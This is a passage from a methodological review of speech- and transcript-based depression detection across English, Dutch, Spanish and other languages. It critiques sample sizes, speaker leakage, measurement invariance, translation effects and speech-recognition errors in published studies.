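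The models also received each person's starting score. A score of 8 has to fall by only one point to drop below the threshold, while a score of 25 has to fall by 18, so the starting score alone probably predicts much of the outcome. Comparing the models with one given only that score would measure what the diaries add. The diary prompts also asked about guilt, anxiety and physical symptoms, which the Hamilton scale rates too.

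Hamilton scores fell by an average of 4.5 points over the week, but Ku and colleagues had no control group. People who join a study because they scored above a threshold tend to score lower the next time, even if their condition hasn't changed, because some of them had an unusually high score on the first day. The models may therefore have learned partly to predict this drop.

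## Comparing accuracy across English, Dutch and Spanish

Researchers have trained depression models on speech in English, German, Italian, Korean and other languages, and the models' reported accuracies vary widely. The languages may explain some of this variation, but the studies also differ in their questions, patients and scales. Fisher and colleagues found that accuracy differed by language across the studies they reviewed. When they analysed language together with other study characteristics, only the source of the text still made a significant difference.

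A fairer comparison needs one study that uses the same procedure in several languages. The main example is RADAR-MDD (Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder), which followed people in London, Amsterdam and Barcelona. All had had at least two episodes of major depression, and had met the criteria for it in the two years before joining. Every two weeks, a phone app prompted them to fill in the PHQ-8, read part of a fable aloud, and talk about something they were looking forward to in the next week. *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* (Cummins, Dineley and colleagues, 2023) reports that 585 people were enrolled while the project was collecting speech, and 461 provided enough usable recordings to analyse.

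### What a fair comparison requires

People in each language should respond to the same prompt, which is easiest with a tightly controlled task. *This and that in depression* gave speakers of seven languages the same task, in which they chose between words like "this" and "that". Choosing "this" more often for words linked to pain or sadness was associated with depression in most of the languages. Because everyone responded to the same items, differences between languages could not come from speakers choosing different topics.

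RADAR-MDD used the same question at every site, but people answered it in different circumstances. Recording began in London in August 2019 and at the other two sites in December, so a larger share of the Dutch and Spanish recordings were made during the pandemic. In *Identifying depression-related topics in smartphone-collected free-response speech recordings*, Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2023) sorted the English answers by topic and found a group of people who had nothing to look forward to because of Covid restrictions. During such restrictions, answers may depend more on the local lockdown than on the speaker's mood.

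The people should also be similar across languages, with a similar spread of depression scores. The table describes the free answers. The numbers of people and recordings and the people's ages come from Campbell, Dineley and colleagues (2022), *Detecting the Severity of Major Depressive Disorder from Speech*. The other rows use a somewhat different selection of recordings from Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, whose group averages are enough to calculate the overall mean and standard deviation.

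| | English (London) | Dutch (Amsterdam) | Spanish (Barcelona) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 258 | 101 | 104 |
| Recordings | 3,500 | 1,192 | 916 |
| Average age | 45 | 42 | 54 |
| Average words per answer | 33.6 | 34.6 | 28.4 |
| Average PHQ-8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Standard deviation of PHQ-8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Recordings by women | 77% | 74% | 63% |

These small differences in spread have a large effect on R². A model with a root mean squared error of 5 points in all three languages would have an R² of 0.35 in English, 0.21 in Dutch and 0.43 in Spanish. A reader comparing R² would conclude that the model works twice as well in Spanish as in Dutch, although its typical error is the same. Researchers should therefore also report the error in points and the error from always predicting the mean score in that language.

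The people who provide usable recordings can also differ between sites. Cummins and colleagues found that Spanish participants who gave usable free answers had more years of education than those who did not, but found no such difference in London or Amsterdam.

Speech recognition should work equally well in each language. Perez-Toro and colleagues transcribed the recordings with Whisper and quote word error rates of about 2.6% for English, 4 to 5% for Dutch and 5.3% for Spanish. An average answer would therefore contain about one wrong word in English and one and a half in Dutch or Spanish. These rates come from clean recordings of people reading aloud, and the Spanish rate is for a version of Whisper adapted to Spanish. Errors are probably more common when people speak freely into a phone.

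The language models and word lists should also be equally good in each language. Four of the seven models that Perez-Toro and colleagues compared were trained only or mainly on English text. Such a model can still embed a Dutch sentence, but the embedding probably captures less of the sentence's meaning.

### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing in each translation?

A comparison of accuracy also assumes that a PHQ-8 score of 12 means the same in London and Barcelona. This property, called measurement invariance, holds if people with equally severe depression are equally likely to give each answer, whichever translation they fill in.

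To test it, researchers usually model the answer to each item as

xⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼη + εⱼ

where xⱼ is the answer to item j, η is the person's true severity and εⱼ is random error. The slope λⱼ is how much the answer rises with severity, and the intercept νⱼ is the expected answer when η is 0. Researchers fit the model to both language groups, then force the slopes to be equal, and finally the intercepts as well. If the model fits clearly worse after one of these steps, the translations differ in that respect. Equal slopes are called metric invariance, and equal slopes and intercepts are called scalar invariance. A common cut-off for all languages needs scalar invariance.

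If the wording of four items in one translation led people to answer 0.25 points higher on each at the same severity, their totals would rise by one point on average. A model trained only in that language would learn the shift, so its R² would not change. But some people who would have scored 9 would score 10 and count as positive screens, so a study that classifies people by that cut-off would group them slightly differently in that language than in the others. A model trained on all the languages together might learn to give speakers of that language higher scores.

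Unequal slopes are worse for prediction. If answers in one translation of the questionnaire follow severity less closely, and the random error is the same size, the total score is less reliable. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.50 with true severity in both languages, and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.85 in one and 0.70 in the other. The formula for measurement error would then give a maximum R² of about 0.21 in the first language and 0.18 in the second, a difference due entirely to the questionnaire.

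PHQ scores may not be comparable across translations. The best PHQ-9 cut-off was lower in the Argentine study than in the Icelandic one. Differences between the translations could explain this, but so could differences between the patients or the diagnostic interviews. The Argentine cut-off is also weak evidence about Spain, where both the wording and the population differ. Cummins and colleagues report no test of invariance for the three RADAR-MDD sites, so the higher average score in Barcelona could reflect more severe depression or a translation that produces higher totals.

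### Word features that correlate with severity but do not predict it

In *Multilingual Lexical Feature Analysis of Spoken Language for Predicting Major Depression*, Tokareva, Dineley and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,836 RADAR-MDD recordings from 586 people. They used linear mixed-effects models to look for easily interpreted features of word use that were associated with PHQ-8 scores. These models can account for each person's usual level of depression when the same people are recorded repeatedly.

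In English, seven features were associated with severity, including measures of vocabulary variety and the use of absolutist words. In Dutch, only words per sentence and the frequency of positive words were associated with it, and in the recordings from Spain, no features were. Tokareva and colleagues then trained four kinds of regression model on the word features and on embeddings to predict the scores. The predictions were near chance in all three languages. Faults such as speaker leakage, or selecting features on the whole sample, usually make a model look better than it is, so they are unlikely to explain this result.

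It may seem odd that seven features were associated with depression and yet could not predict it. An association is statistically significant if it is too large to be a likely product of chance, and with thousands of recordings a tiny association can pass that test. For n independent recordings, a correlation r is roughly r × √n standard errors from zero. With 3,500 recordings and a correlation of 0.06, that is

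0.06 × √3,500 ≈ 3.5

which is clearly significant. But a correlation of 0.06 explains only 0.36% of the variation in scores. If the standard deviation of PHQ-8 scores is 6.20 points, using that feature would lower the root mean squared error to 6.19.

Seven such features, if they were unrelated to one another, would together explain 2.5% of the variation and lower the error to 6.12. Even that gain is optimistic, because the model has to estimate the features' weights from limited data. In an ordinary regression with k features and n training cases, this estimation adds about k/n of the variance to the squared error. Repeated recordings of one person are not independent, and if the training data were equivalent to only 300 independent recordings, the added error would be 7/300, or 2.3%, which would cancel almost all of the gain. An uncompressed, unpenalised embedding would add far more error.

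A trial with much more text per person had a similar result. O'Dea and colleagues' predictions of anxiety had a significant correlation of 0.17 with actual scores but explained only 3% of the variance.

Tokareva and colleagues found seven features associated with severity in English, two in Dutch and none in Spanish, but sample size alone could produce this order because larger samples detect more associations. Suppose that ten features correlate with severity at 0.06 in every language, and that the 3,500 English, 1,192 Dutch and 916 Spanish recordings are equivalent to half as many independent ones. A conventional significance test would then detect, on average, about seven of the ten features in English, three in Dutch and two or three in Spanish. The probability of detecting none in Spanish would be about 6% if the features were unrelated to each other, and higher if they overlapped. The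 counts therefore do not show that depression affects word use more in English, although they do not rule out a weaker association in Spanish.

To compare languages, researchers should test whether the size of each association differs between them, instead of counting how many are significant in each.

### Classifying recordings with language models

Perez-Toro and colleagues used the same corpus for the easier task of telling recordings with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more from those with a lower score. They converted each transcript into an embedding with one of seven language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. They used 70% of the recordings for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with no speaker in more than one set.

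The researchers repeated the experiment with different samples to see whether age and gender affected the results. All the samples had equal numbers of high and low scores. Some also had equal numbers in four age groups, equal numbers of men and women, or both. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the seven models, where guessing would score 50%.

| Sample balanced for | English | Dutch | Spanish |
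|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 62% | 61% | 68% |
| Severity and age | 65% | 58% | 51% |
| Severity and gender | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| Severity, age and gender | 58% | 55% | 57% |

Each language scores best in at least one row. Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that accuracy was generally highest in English, and suggest this is because the language models were trained on more English text. The order in the last row matches theirs, but its three figures span only three points.

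These differences have to be compared with the margin of error. The paper gives 208 recordings per experiment, which would leave about 31 for testing. Most of the percentages for the samples balanced by age or gender fit test sets of 28 to 42 recordings. With 32 recordings and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 32) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two languages, each tested on 32 recordings, has a standard error of about 12 points, so it would have to be about 24 points to be statistically significant.

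The largest accuracy gap between languages in these balanced samples was 25 percentage points. FlanT5, a language model from Google, scored 75% in English and 50% in Spanish when the samples were balanced for age, and GPT-2 had a gap of the same size. But seven models, three pairs of languages and three kinds of balancing make 63 comparisons. About three of them would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance, even if accuracy did not differ between languages.

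Averaged over the seven models and the three balanced samples, accuracy is 59% for English, 58% for Dutch and 56% for Spanish, so no clear difference between the languages remains. There is still weak evidence that the models did better than guessing, because eight of the 63 balanced results are significantly above 50% on their own, compared with one or two expected by chance.

The samples balanced only for severity were apparently larger, since the reported percentages match 167 correct out of 266 in English (62.78%), 52 out of 86 in Dutch (60.47%) and 47 out of 66 in Spanish (71.21%). At these sizes, the standard errors are about 3 points in English, 5 in Dutch and 6 in Spanish, or more if several recordings came from one person. The seven-model averages for English and Spanish, 62% and 68%, are still too close to tell apart. Only GPT-2's gap of 16 points, between 76% in Spanish and 60%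 in English, is large compared with its error. GPT-2 learned from English text, so it is hard to see why it would understand Spanish answers better.

Larger test sets probably came with larger training sets. If so, balancing the samples for age or gender also reduced the training data, and the lower accuracy afterwards may have nothing to do with age or gender.

Perez-Toro and colleagues report that paired t-tests found significant differences between languages for six of the seven models, but they do not explain which scores they paired. They say they averaged five runs of each experiment, yet the balanced figures are mostly whole-number fractions of a single test set, such as 17/32, which is unlikely for averages of five runs. If the tests compared reruns on overlapping recordings, they accounted for how much the results vary between reruns but not how much they would vary with different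 patients.

The highest score in each language is an even less reliable guide to accuracy. If seven models all have a true accuracy of 58% and their errors correlate at 0.5, the highest of their scores on 32 recordings will average about 66%. The nine best balanced results in the study average 67%.

### How age and gender can reveal the answer

Age and gender may have helped the classifiers in the samples balanced only for severity, by different amounts in each language. High scorers were on average six years younger than low scorers in English and eight years younger in Dutch, but the gap in Spanish was only one year. If ages are roughly normally distributed, predicting severity from exact age alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 58% in English, 60% in Dutch and 52% in Spanish.

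The seven Dutch results on samples balanced only for severity ranged from 59 to 65%, so age alone would have predicted severity almost as well as those models did. But a transcript reveals age only indirectly, for example when someone mentions coursework or grandchildren, so age probably explains less of the models' accuracy than this comparison suggests. The Dutch average also fell by only three points when the samples were balanced for age.

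In Spanish, gender was the bigger clue. Women made 70% of the high-severity recordings and 54% of the low-severity ones, so always predicting "high" for a woman and "low" for a man would give a balanced accuracy of about 58%. In English and Dutch it would give about 50%, because the proportions were almost the same in both groups. Spanish transcripts also often reveal the speaker's gender, since a tired woman says "estoy cansada" and a tired man says "estoy cansado". Average Spanish accuracy fell from 68% to 60% when samples were balanced for gender, which fits this explanation, though a smaller training set could also have caused the drop.

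Perez-Toro and colleagues also compared accuracy between groups. The accuracy of MentalBERT, a model trained on Reddit posts about mental health, differed by about 20 percentage points between men and women. But the combined test set from all three languages apparently held only 64 recordings when balanced for both age and gender. With 32 recordings per gender, the difference has a standard error of about 12 points. With 16 recordings per age group, each group's accuracy also has a standard error of 12 points. The study is therefore too small to show which groups the models are less accurate for, or that they are equally accurate for all groups.

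The classification results are consistent with those of Tokareva and colleagues, whose models predicted scores at near chance. If a classifier's outputs are roughly normally distributed, a balanced accuracy of 62%, the English average, means they have a correlation of about 0.29 with whether a person is above the cut-off. If the outputs carry no other information about severity, this corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 for the PHQ-8 score. The root mean squared error would fall from 6.2 to 6.0 points, and some of that gain could come from age.

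### Why these recordings revealed so little

Each recording contains about 30 words, compared with about 1,000 in the interviews that Min and colleagues used, so rare words have little chance of appearing. At the rates that Bauer and colleagues found in German, a 30-word answer would average 0.64 absolutist words for people with major depression and 0.48 for people who had never been depressed. If the words occur independently, about 53% of the depressed speakers' answers and 62% of the others' would contain none for a model to detect.

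The question may have limited the answers further, because it asked about something pleasant in the future. A person could describe a birthday party without mentioning how they had slept or felt. Cummins and colleagues also told participants that no one would listen to the free answers while the study was running, to discourage messages about suicidal thoughts. This was a sensible precaution, but it may also have discouraged people from mentioning their distress.

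Zhang and colleagues used software to group answers to the question into 29 topics, drawing on 3,919 English recordings from 265 people, and compared the PHQ-8 scores. In 302 recordings, from 101 people, the speaker had nothing to look forward to. The median score in this group was 13, compared with 5 for people who talked about a holiday. In a separate study of 57 people, those with nothing to look forward to also had a high median score, 17 on the PHQ-9.

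Having nothing to look forward to is a plausible sign of depression, since hopelessness is a common feature, but it came up in only 8% of the recordings. A quarter of those had a PHQ-8 score of 8 or lower. If recordings that mention it score about three points higher than the rest on average, the topic explains less than 2% of the variation in all the English scores. These answers were also typically only 13 words long, so they gave a model little other information.

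The high scores for some of the other topics are harder to believe. People looking forward to a haircut had a median score of 11, but only 21 people mentioned one. With 29 topics, a few small ones will have high scores by chance.

Answers to positive questions can still show signs of depression. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, patients and healthy people each told a positive and a negative story. In the positive story, patients paused for a total of 31 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for healthy people, and some voice features were related to BDI scores only in that story. However, the study measured the sound and timing of speech rather than its words, and comparing patients with healthy people gives a larger contrast than comparing people who have all had depression.

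The German voice diaries, which were longer and in which participants were asked directly about their mood, gave an R² of 0.20 among patients. This suggests that longer answers about mood help prediction, but the studies also differ in their language models, scales and participants. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same people both questions, and by cutting the longer answers to 30 words to see how much accuracy falls.

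The comparison would also need more Dutch and Spanish recordings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy between two languages, a study would have to test about 1,500 independent recordings in each, or about 380 for a difference of 10 points. Perez-Toro and colleagues tested only 15% of a reduced sample, which was too few recordings to detect even a large difference. They had 820 Dutch and 812 Spanish recordings in total, so they might have been able to detect a large difference by using cross-validation to test all of them.

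### Slower speech in all three languages

In RADAR-MDD, Cummins and colleagues measured 28 features of the sound and timing of speech. They found that, in all three languages, people read the fable more slowly when their PHQ-8 scores were higher. For each standard deviation increase in speaking rate, scores were 0.20 points lower in English (95% interval 0.07 to 0.32), 0.44 lower in Dutch (0.21 to 0.69) and 0.27 lower in Spanish (0.02 to 0.51). People with higher scores also read more quietly.

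The three estimates are close enough that chance could explain the differences. Reading aloud makes languages easier to compare, because everyone in a country reads the same words and the topic cannot affect the speaking rate. In the free answers, slower speech was associated with higher scores in English and Dutch but not clearly in Spanish. Tokareva and colleagues also found no associations with word use in Spanish. The Spanish free answers were the shortest and the fewest, which may explain both results.

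Speaking rate during reading was consistently associated with depression scores, but the association is too weak to be useful for prediction. Even in Dutch, where it was strongest, speaking rate explained well under 1% of the variation in scores. Cummins and colleagues caution that their group-level findings have limited use for spotting changes in one person.

Campbell and colleagues combined many more properties of the sound in a neural network and reported much higher accuracy on the free answers: 79% in English, 77% in Dutch and 75% in Spanish. These figures differ by less than the variation between test folds, so they are no evidence that the network works better in one language. Campbell and colleagues describe their folds as "speaker-stratified", which does not make clear whether each speaker's recordings were kept in the same fold. If they were not, speaker leakage could have raised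 the accuracy in every language, because each person recorded about nine to fourteen free answers. The similar results would then not be evidence that the network had found a sign of depression common to all three languages. Testing the network on new speakers would settle this, and a harder test would then be to train a model in one language and predict scores in another.

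## Moving a model to another language or population

A clinic that adopts a finished model will often use it on people who differ from those in the original study, for example by speaking another language, having another illness or being much older. Researchers check whether the model is still accurate through external validation, which means testing it, unchanged, on people from another place, time or population.

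### Four ways to test across languages

Researchers describe several different experiments as "cross-lingual", and these support different conclusions.

| Design | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same language: train and test a separate model in each language | The method works in each language | Whether any one model works in a new language |
| Direct transfer: train in one language, test in another | The finished model works on new speakers of a new language | If it fails, whether language, patients, scale or microphone was the cause |
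| Pooled: train on several languages together | One model can serve all of them | Whether it would work in a language outside the pool |
| Translate first: translate the transcripts, then apply a model built for the other language | The translator and model work together | What the translation lost, unless researchers also score the originals |

Speaker leakage in a same-language test can make direct transfer look worse than it is, because the model can recognise training speakers in that test but not in a test on a different group of people. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 when pieces of the same Mandarin recordings were in both the training and test data. If direct transfer were compared with the 0.93, part of the apparent loss would come from the leak rather than the change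 of language.

### From English to Mandarin

Pattanayak and colleagues tried three of the four designs on sound recordings of English interviews from E-DAIC and Mandarin interviews from MODMA, a public dataset of 52 people recorded in Lanzhou, China. WavLM, a speech model pretrained on 94,000 hours of English, turned each three-second piece into an embedding. A classifier labelled each piece, and each speaker got the label given to most of their pieces. The Mandarin test set had five depressed and five healthy speakers.

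| Training data for the logistic regression | Depressed speakers found | Healthy speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| English and Mandarin | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The model trained in English labelled every Mandarin speaker healthy. It may have found no sign of depression in Mandarin, or it may have ranked the speakers sensibly but scored them all below its cut-off for depression. These counts are not enough to tell which happened, and a lower cut-off would fix only the second problem.

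The gain from pooled training is also uncertain. Coin tosses would classify at least eight of ten speakers correctly about 5% of the time, and the researchers tested 240 combinations of models, settings and training data. For individual pieces, the pooled model's AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

A larger version of WavLM did better than a smaller one in English but worse in Mandarin. The researchers call this finding robust and suggest that the larger model had specialised more in English sounds. But their confidence intervals are only about ±0.03, which is implausibly narrow for ten speakers. The intervals probably reflect variation among the 2,394 test pieces, so they are a poor guide to how the models would compare on ten other people.

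Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, report much better results on the same 52 people. They applied a neural network design that had worked on Italian speech to Mandarin and reached an F1 of up to 89.6%, which they describe as strong generalisation across languages. However, they apparently trained the network afresh on the Mandarin recordings, so the result supports reusing the design, not reusing a model already trained on Italian. They also cite an English-trained model that was only 48.72% accurate on Mandarin.

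Transfer between European languages may be easier. Tao and colleagues cite a study of German, Hungarian and Italian speakers in which models had a root mean squared error of 8.27 to 9.83 points when predicting severity in a language they had not been trained on. The error was only 5.09 for models trained on German and Hungarian and tested on Italian, but this may be because the Italian scores varied less.

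### From English interviews to German speakers with multiple sclerosis

*Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* changed both the language and the population. It trained classifiers on 135 DAIC-WOZ interviews and tested them on 44 other DAIC-WOZ participants and 50 German-speaking patients with multiple sclerosis (MS). Both MS and depression can slow or distort speech. The MS patients described the day's weather and a memory prompted by the word "grass".

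The best classifier without feature selection had a balanced accuracy of 66% (95% interval 54 to 80%). With selection, a classifier that used only the pleasantness of the speaker's emotion (valence) reached 74% (60 to 84%). The two intervals mostly overlap. The researchers selected features using only the English training interviews, so the selection did not use the test data. But they tried three learning algorithms on six sets of features and highlighted the best test results, which favours combinations that did well by chance.

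Neither figure describes the German speakers alone, because the published sensitivities and specificities fit a test set that pools both groups. That set had 17 depressed people, only four of whom had MS. The valence classifier found all 13 depressed people when tested on the English speakers alone, and 13 of 17 in the pooled test. If both tests used the same fitted model, it missed all four depressed patients with MS. The models may have differed, though, because some of the paper's other figures only make sense if they did. Either way, the 74% is not evidence that the classifier works in MS.

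The researchers also rescaled the features separately in each dataset. This removes overall differences between the recordings, such as a quieter microphone, and probably helps transfer. A clinic using this method would need recordings from a group of its own patients before it could score anyone.

Predictions from the transcripts were less accurate than those from the audio. In the pooled test, a multilingual language model's embeddings gave a balanced accuracy of 55%, and word features gave 62%, or 54% after feature selection. The researchers cut the recordings into short segments, which may have left too few words in each.

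### Repeating one method in several languages

In *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models*, Cortal, Guessoum and colleagues analyzed transcripts in four languages without translating them. A multilingual model converted each answer into an embedding, and software grouped similar answers without using depression scores. The researchers then checked whether depression differed between the groups.

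| Speakers | Outcome | Association with cluster |
|---|---|---|
| French, 1,338 from the general population | PHQ-9 score | η² = 0.19 |
| Italian, 116 patients and controls | Diagnosis of depression | V = 0.74 |
| Chinese, 52 patients and controls | Diagnosis of major depression | V = 0.55 |
| Spanish, 90 patients and volunteers | Suicide risk | V = 0.27, unstable |

Here η² is the share of the variation that the clusters account for, and Cramér's V measures association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1. The rows are not comparable because the questions, outcomes and mix of patients differ, and Cortal and colleagues caution against generalising from them. The study did not transfer any model from one language to another. It does suggest that in French, Italian and Chinese alike, people with depression talk about recognisably different things, even when asked about everyday life.

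The French speakers answered several questions, so the effect of the question is easier to see. Clusters of answers about current feelings and sleep were most strongly associated with the PHQ-9, which covers both. For questions about past or future events, η² was 0.05 or less. This is consistent with the weak results from RADAR-MDD, where people talked about something they were looking forward to.

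The Chinese speakers are the same 52 MODMA participants that Tao et al. and Pattanayak et al. used. The three studies, all from 2026, therefore provide evidence about Mandarin from only one small sample.

*This and that in depression* provides a better-matched comparison, though its task did not involve speech. In that study, 3,881 people across seven languages completed the same word-choice task and the PHQ-9. Models trained on people's choices beat the baselines in every language except Chinese. The exception may be due to the sample, since only 59 of the 279 Chinese speakers scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

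### The Vietnamese-Japanese study

*Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* (2025) combined existing recordings of 123 Vietnamese and 128 Japanese people reading set phrases aloud. A classifier trained on both groups used 12 measures of sound to separate people above and below a severity cut-off, with an AUC of 0.993 for the Japanese speakers and 0.913 for the Vietnamese. This difference is hard to interpret because the groups differed in more than language.

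| | Self-report (BDI) | Clinician-rated (Hamilton) |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | AUC 0.913 | No data |
| Japanese | No data | AUC 0.993 |

The gap of 0.08 combines the effects of language and rating scale. Vietnamese uses pitch to distinguish words, which might hide changes in the voice. Self-reports might also be noisier than clinicians' ratings. Language could explain none of the gap, all of it, or more than all of it if the difference in scales narrowed the gap. Reanalyzing these recordings cannot separate the two effects, because nobody in either country had both kinds of score. The simplest way to separate them would be to give both scales to everyone in both countries.

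The Vietnamese speakers were also younger than the Japanese speakers (average age 31 versus 54) and more often women (72% versus 47%), and most were university students or staff. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the AUC, but it can't remove the effects of different recruitment or different phrases.

The researchers mainly credit the clearer diagnoses in the Japanese group, which consisted of patients with major depression and healthy volunteers. But the classifier predicted whether speakers scored above the Hamilton cut-off, not whether they had a diagnosis. Of the 128 Japanese speakers, 93 had a diagnosis and only about 25 were above the cut-off. At least 68 diagnosed patients therefore counted as "no risk", so the classifier was not separating patients from healthy people.

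The overall AUC of 0.934 may also partly reflect the model recognising the speaker's language. About 46% of the Vietnamese speakers were above their cut-off, compared with 20% of the Japanese, so a model that recognised only the language would have a pooled AUC of about 0.65. Accuracy measured within each country avoids this problem.

The accuracy within each country may be too high for another reason. The researchers describe choosing the 12 features from 6,373 before they began nested cross-validation, which suggests they used everyone's data, including the test participants'. They also favoured features whose AUC was similar in the two countries, which partly explains why these features work in both. To test for a shared "voice signature" of depression, they could choose the features and fit the model in one country, then test it in the other.

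### When word counts do not carry over

*Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* reports that the use of "I" differed more between countries than between depressed and healthy speakers. "I" made up 5.6% of depressed speakers' words and 4.3% of healthy speakers' words. By country, it made up 7.5% in Northern Ireland, 3.8% in Italy and 3.5% in Russia. Country had an η² of 0.49 for this word category, and depression had 0.11. Grammar explains much of the difference between countries, at least in Italian, where speakers can leave out "I" because the verb ending usually shows who is speaking.

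Negations show what would happen to a simple screening rule.

| Negations, % of words | Healthy | Depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | 0.97 | 1.84 |
| Italy | 1.93 | 3.20 |
| Russia | 2.69 | 2.79 |

A rule that flags anyone above 1.4%, the midpoint for Northern Ireland, would flag the average healthy Italian and the average healthy Russian. Moving the cut-off to about 2.6% would solve much of the problem in Italy, but no cut-off would help in Russia, where the two groups hardly differ.

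The Russian result may have little to do with the language. The Russian speakers were students with an average age of 17, and the researchers grouped them using a questionnaire. The depressed speakers in the other two countries had a diagnosis and were in their mid-forties on average.

A clinic can correct a shift in level by recalibrating the model. It collects real scores y from some local patients alongside the model's predictions ŷ, and fits

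y = a + b × ŷ

where a corrects predictions that are too high or too low overall and b corrects their spread. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, 100 local patients are enough to estimate the average error to within about 1 point. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, however, so it can't rescue a model whose features have no relationship with depression in the new group.

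### Translating first

Translation lets researchers use English tools on other languages. Min and colleagues had no Korean dictionary for LIWC, so they machine-translated their Korean interview transcripts into English and counted the English words. Words about death had the strongest association with severity, which is plausible because such words usually keep their meaning in translation.

Translation is more likely to distort grammatical features. Korean speakers often leave out "I", but English sentences need a subject, so the translation software has to supply one. A count of "I" then partly measures how the software fills in missing subjects. Min and colleagues found no association between "I" and severity. They suggest this might be because of Korean grammar or because everyone in the sample was a patient. They did not check the translations by hand or compare their results with a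 model based on the original Korean.

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tried to measure how much translation lowers classification performance. They used eight sets of online posts in six languages, labelled for depression or suicidal thoughts. Software translated each post into English and back, and language models classified both versions. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 omni's F1 on Portuguese posts fell from 0.94 to 0.87 after translation.

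With this prompting, GPT-4 omni lost exactly 0.07 on each of the eight datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost exactly 0.06 on each. Real translation errors in Thai blogs and Spanish tweets should not lower performance by the same amount to two decimal places. The figures are also inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that Spanish and Arabic lost more than Portuguese, Russian and Bengali. The experiment is weak evidence about the size of the loss until someone repeats it. A round trip also involves two translations, while a clinic would need only one.

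Researchers can also use translation to change the language while keeping the content the same. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation. The models sorted each post into one of four levels of depression severity and underestimated severity more often in Chinese. Differences between patients or scales can't explain this, because the posts were the same. But the instructions for the Chinese posts were also in Chinese, so either the instructions or the posts may have caused the shift. A translation that softened the distress would also lead the models to underestimate severity.

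A language model can also work on the original transcript without translation. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) used one English prompt for English, Spanish and Korean interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia. For open conversations, the model underestimated total scores on a general psychiatric scale by an average of 10.4 points in English, 6.9 in Korean and 4.8 in Spanish. For structured interviews about symptoms, the average error was 2.3 points or less in all three languages. The kind of interview affected the error more than the language did, though the patients in each language may have differed in severity.

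### How speech-recognition errors reach the score

Speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects than with others. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems make fewer mistakes overall, but a system with a low average error rate can still make more mistakes for one group than for another.

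These transcription mistakes affect the depression score by changing the features it is based on. Across the three countries in the word-count study, negations averaged 2.61% of words for depressed speakers and 1.86% for healthy ones. If a system missed one negation in five for speakers with a certain accent, a depressed speaker's 2.61% would fall to 2.09%, about 70% of the way to the healthy average. A model that relied on this feature would underestimate severity for speakers with that accent. Random errors instead blur the differences between patients and make the scores less informative for everyone with that accent.

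Embeddings and prompted language models use the meaning of a sentence, so one wrong word can affect their results more. If speech recognition software transcribes "I'm not sleeping" as "I'm now sleeping", the transcript shows the opposite of the symptom.

Automatic transcription can also get punctuation wrong. In the word-count study, Whisper's transcripts averaged 13 words per sentence in English, 42 in Italian and 69 in Russian. The Russian recordings averaged only 110 words, so a typical transcript was divided into just one or two sentences. Whisper probably left out most of the full stops, so a model that treated long sentences as a sign of mental state would be measuring missing punctuation.

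Min and colleagues checked their Korean transcripts and found that at most about 1% of characters were wrong, with no significant relationship between errors and depression severity. But they reviewed only 2% of 304 transcripts, or about six, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. A more useful check would be to transcribe some recordings from each accent group by hand, score the manual and automatic transcripts with the model, and compare the scores. The word error rate alone doesn't measure whether the errors affect words the model uses.

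### Differences between groups who share a language

Speakers of the same language also differ in what they talk about. When Cortal and colleagues asked the French speakers to describe their last 24 hours, the clusters of answers accounted for 27% of the variation in age, and men and women tended to fall into different clusters. Answers about mood and sleep also divided partly by age. One cluster, with an average age of 69, was about waking at night to urinate, and another, with an average age of 24, was about exams and workload. The two clusters had almost the same average PHQ-9 score, 5.8 and 6.2. A model trained mainly on students could learn to treat worry about exams as a sign of mild symptoms, and would have few examples of how retired people describe the same level of distress.

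The words associated with depression can also differ by race. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white Americans matched on other characteristics. More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" in social media posts among white participants, but not among Black participants. Models that predicted severity from the posts did relatively well for white participants and poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on posts by Black participants.

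More varied training data alone would therefore not have closed the gap. Black participants may have revealed less about their mood on social media, or the questionnaire may have measured their depression less accurately. The language tools may also have captured less of the meaning in their posts. The study used written posts, so the gap could be smaller or larger in speech, though speech recognition errors would add to it.

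## Language models as raters of depression

A prompted language model has not been fitted to one group of patients, so it seems to avoid the problems of applying a trained model to new people. Since it learns nothing from the patients' real scores, it seems that it cannot overfit and that no patients need to be held out for validation.

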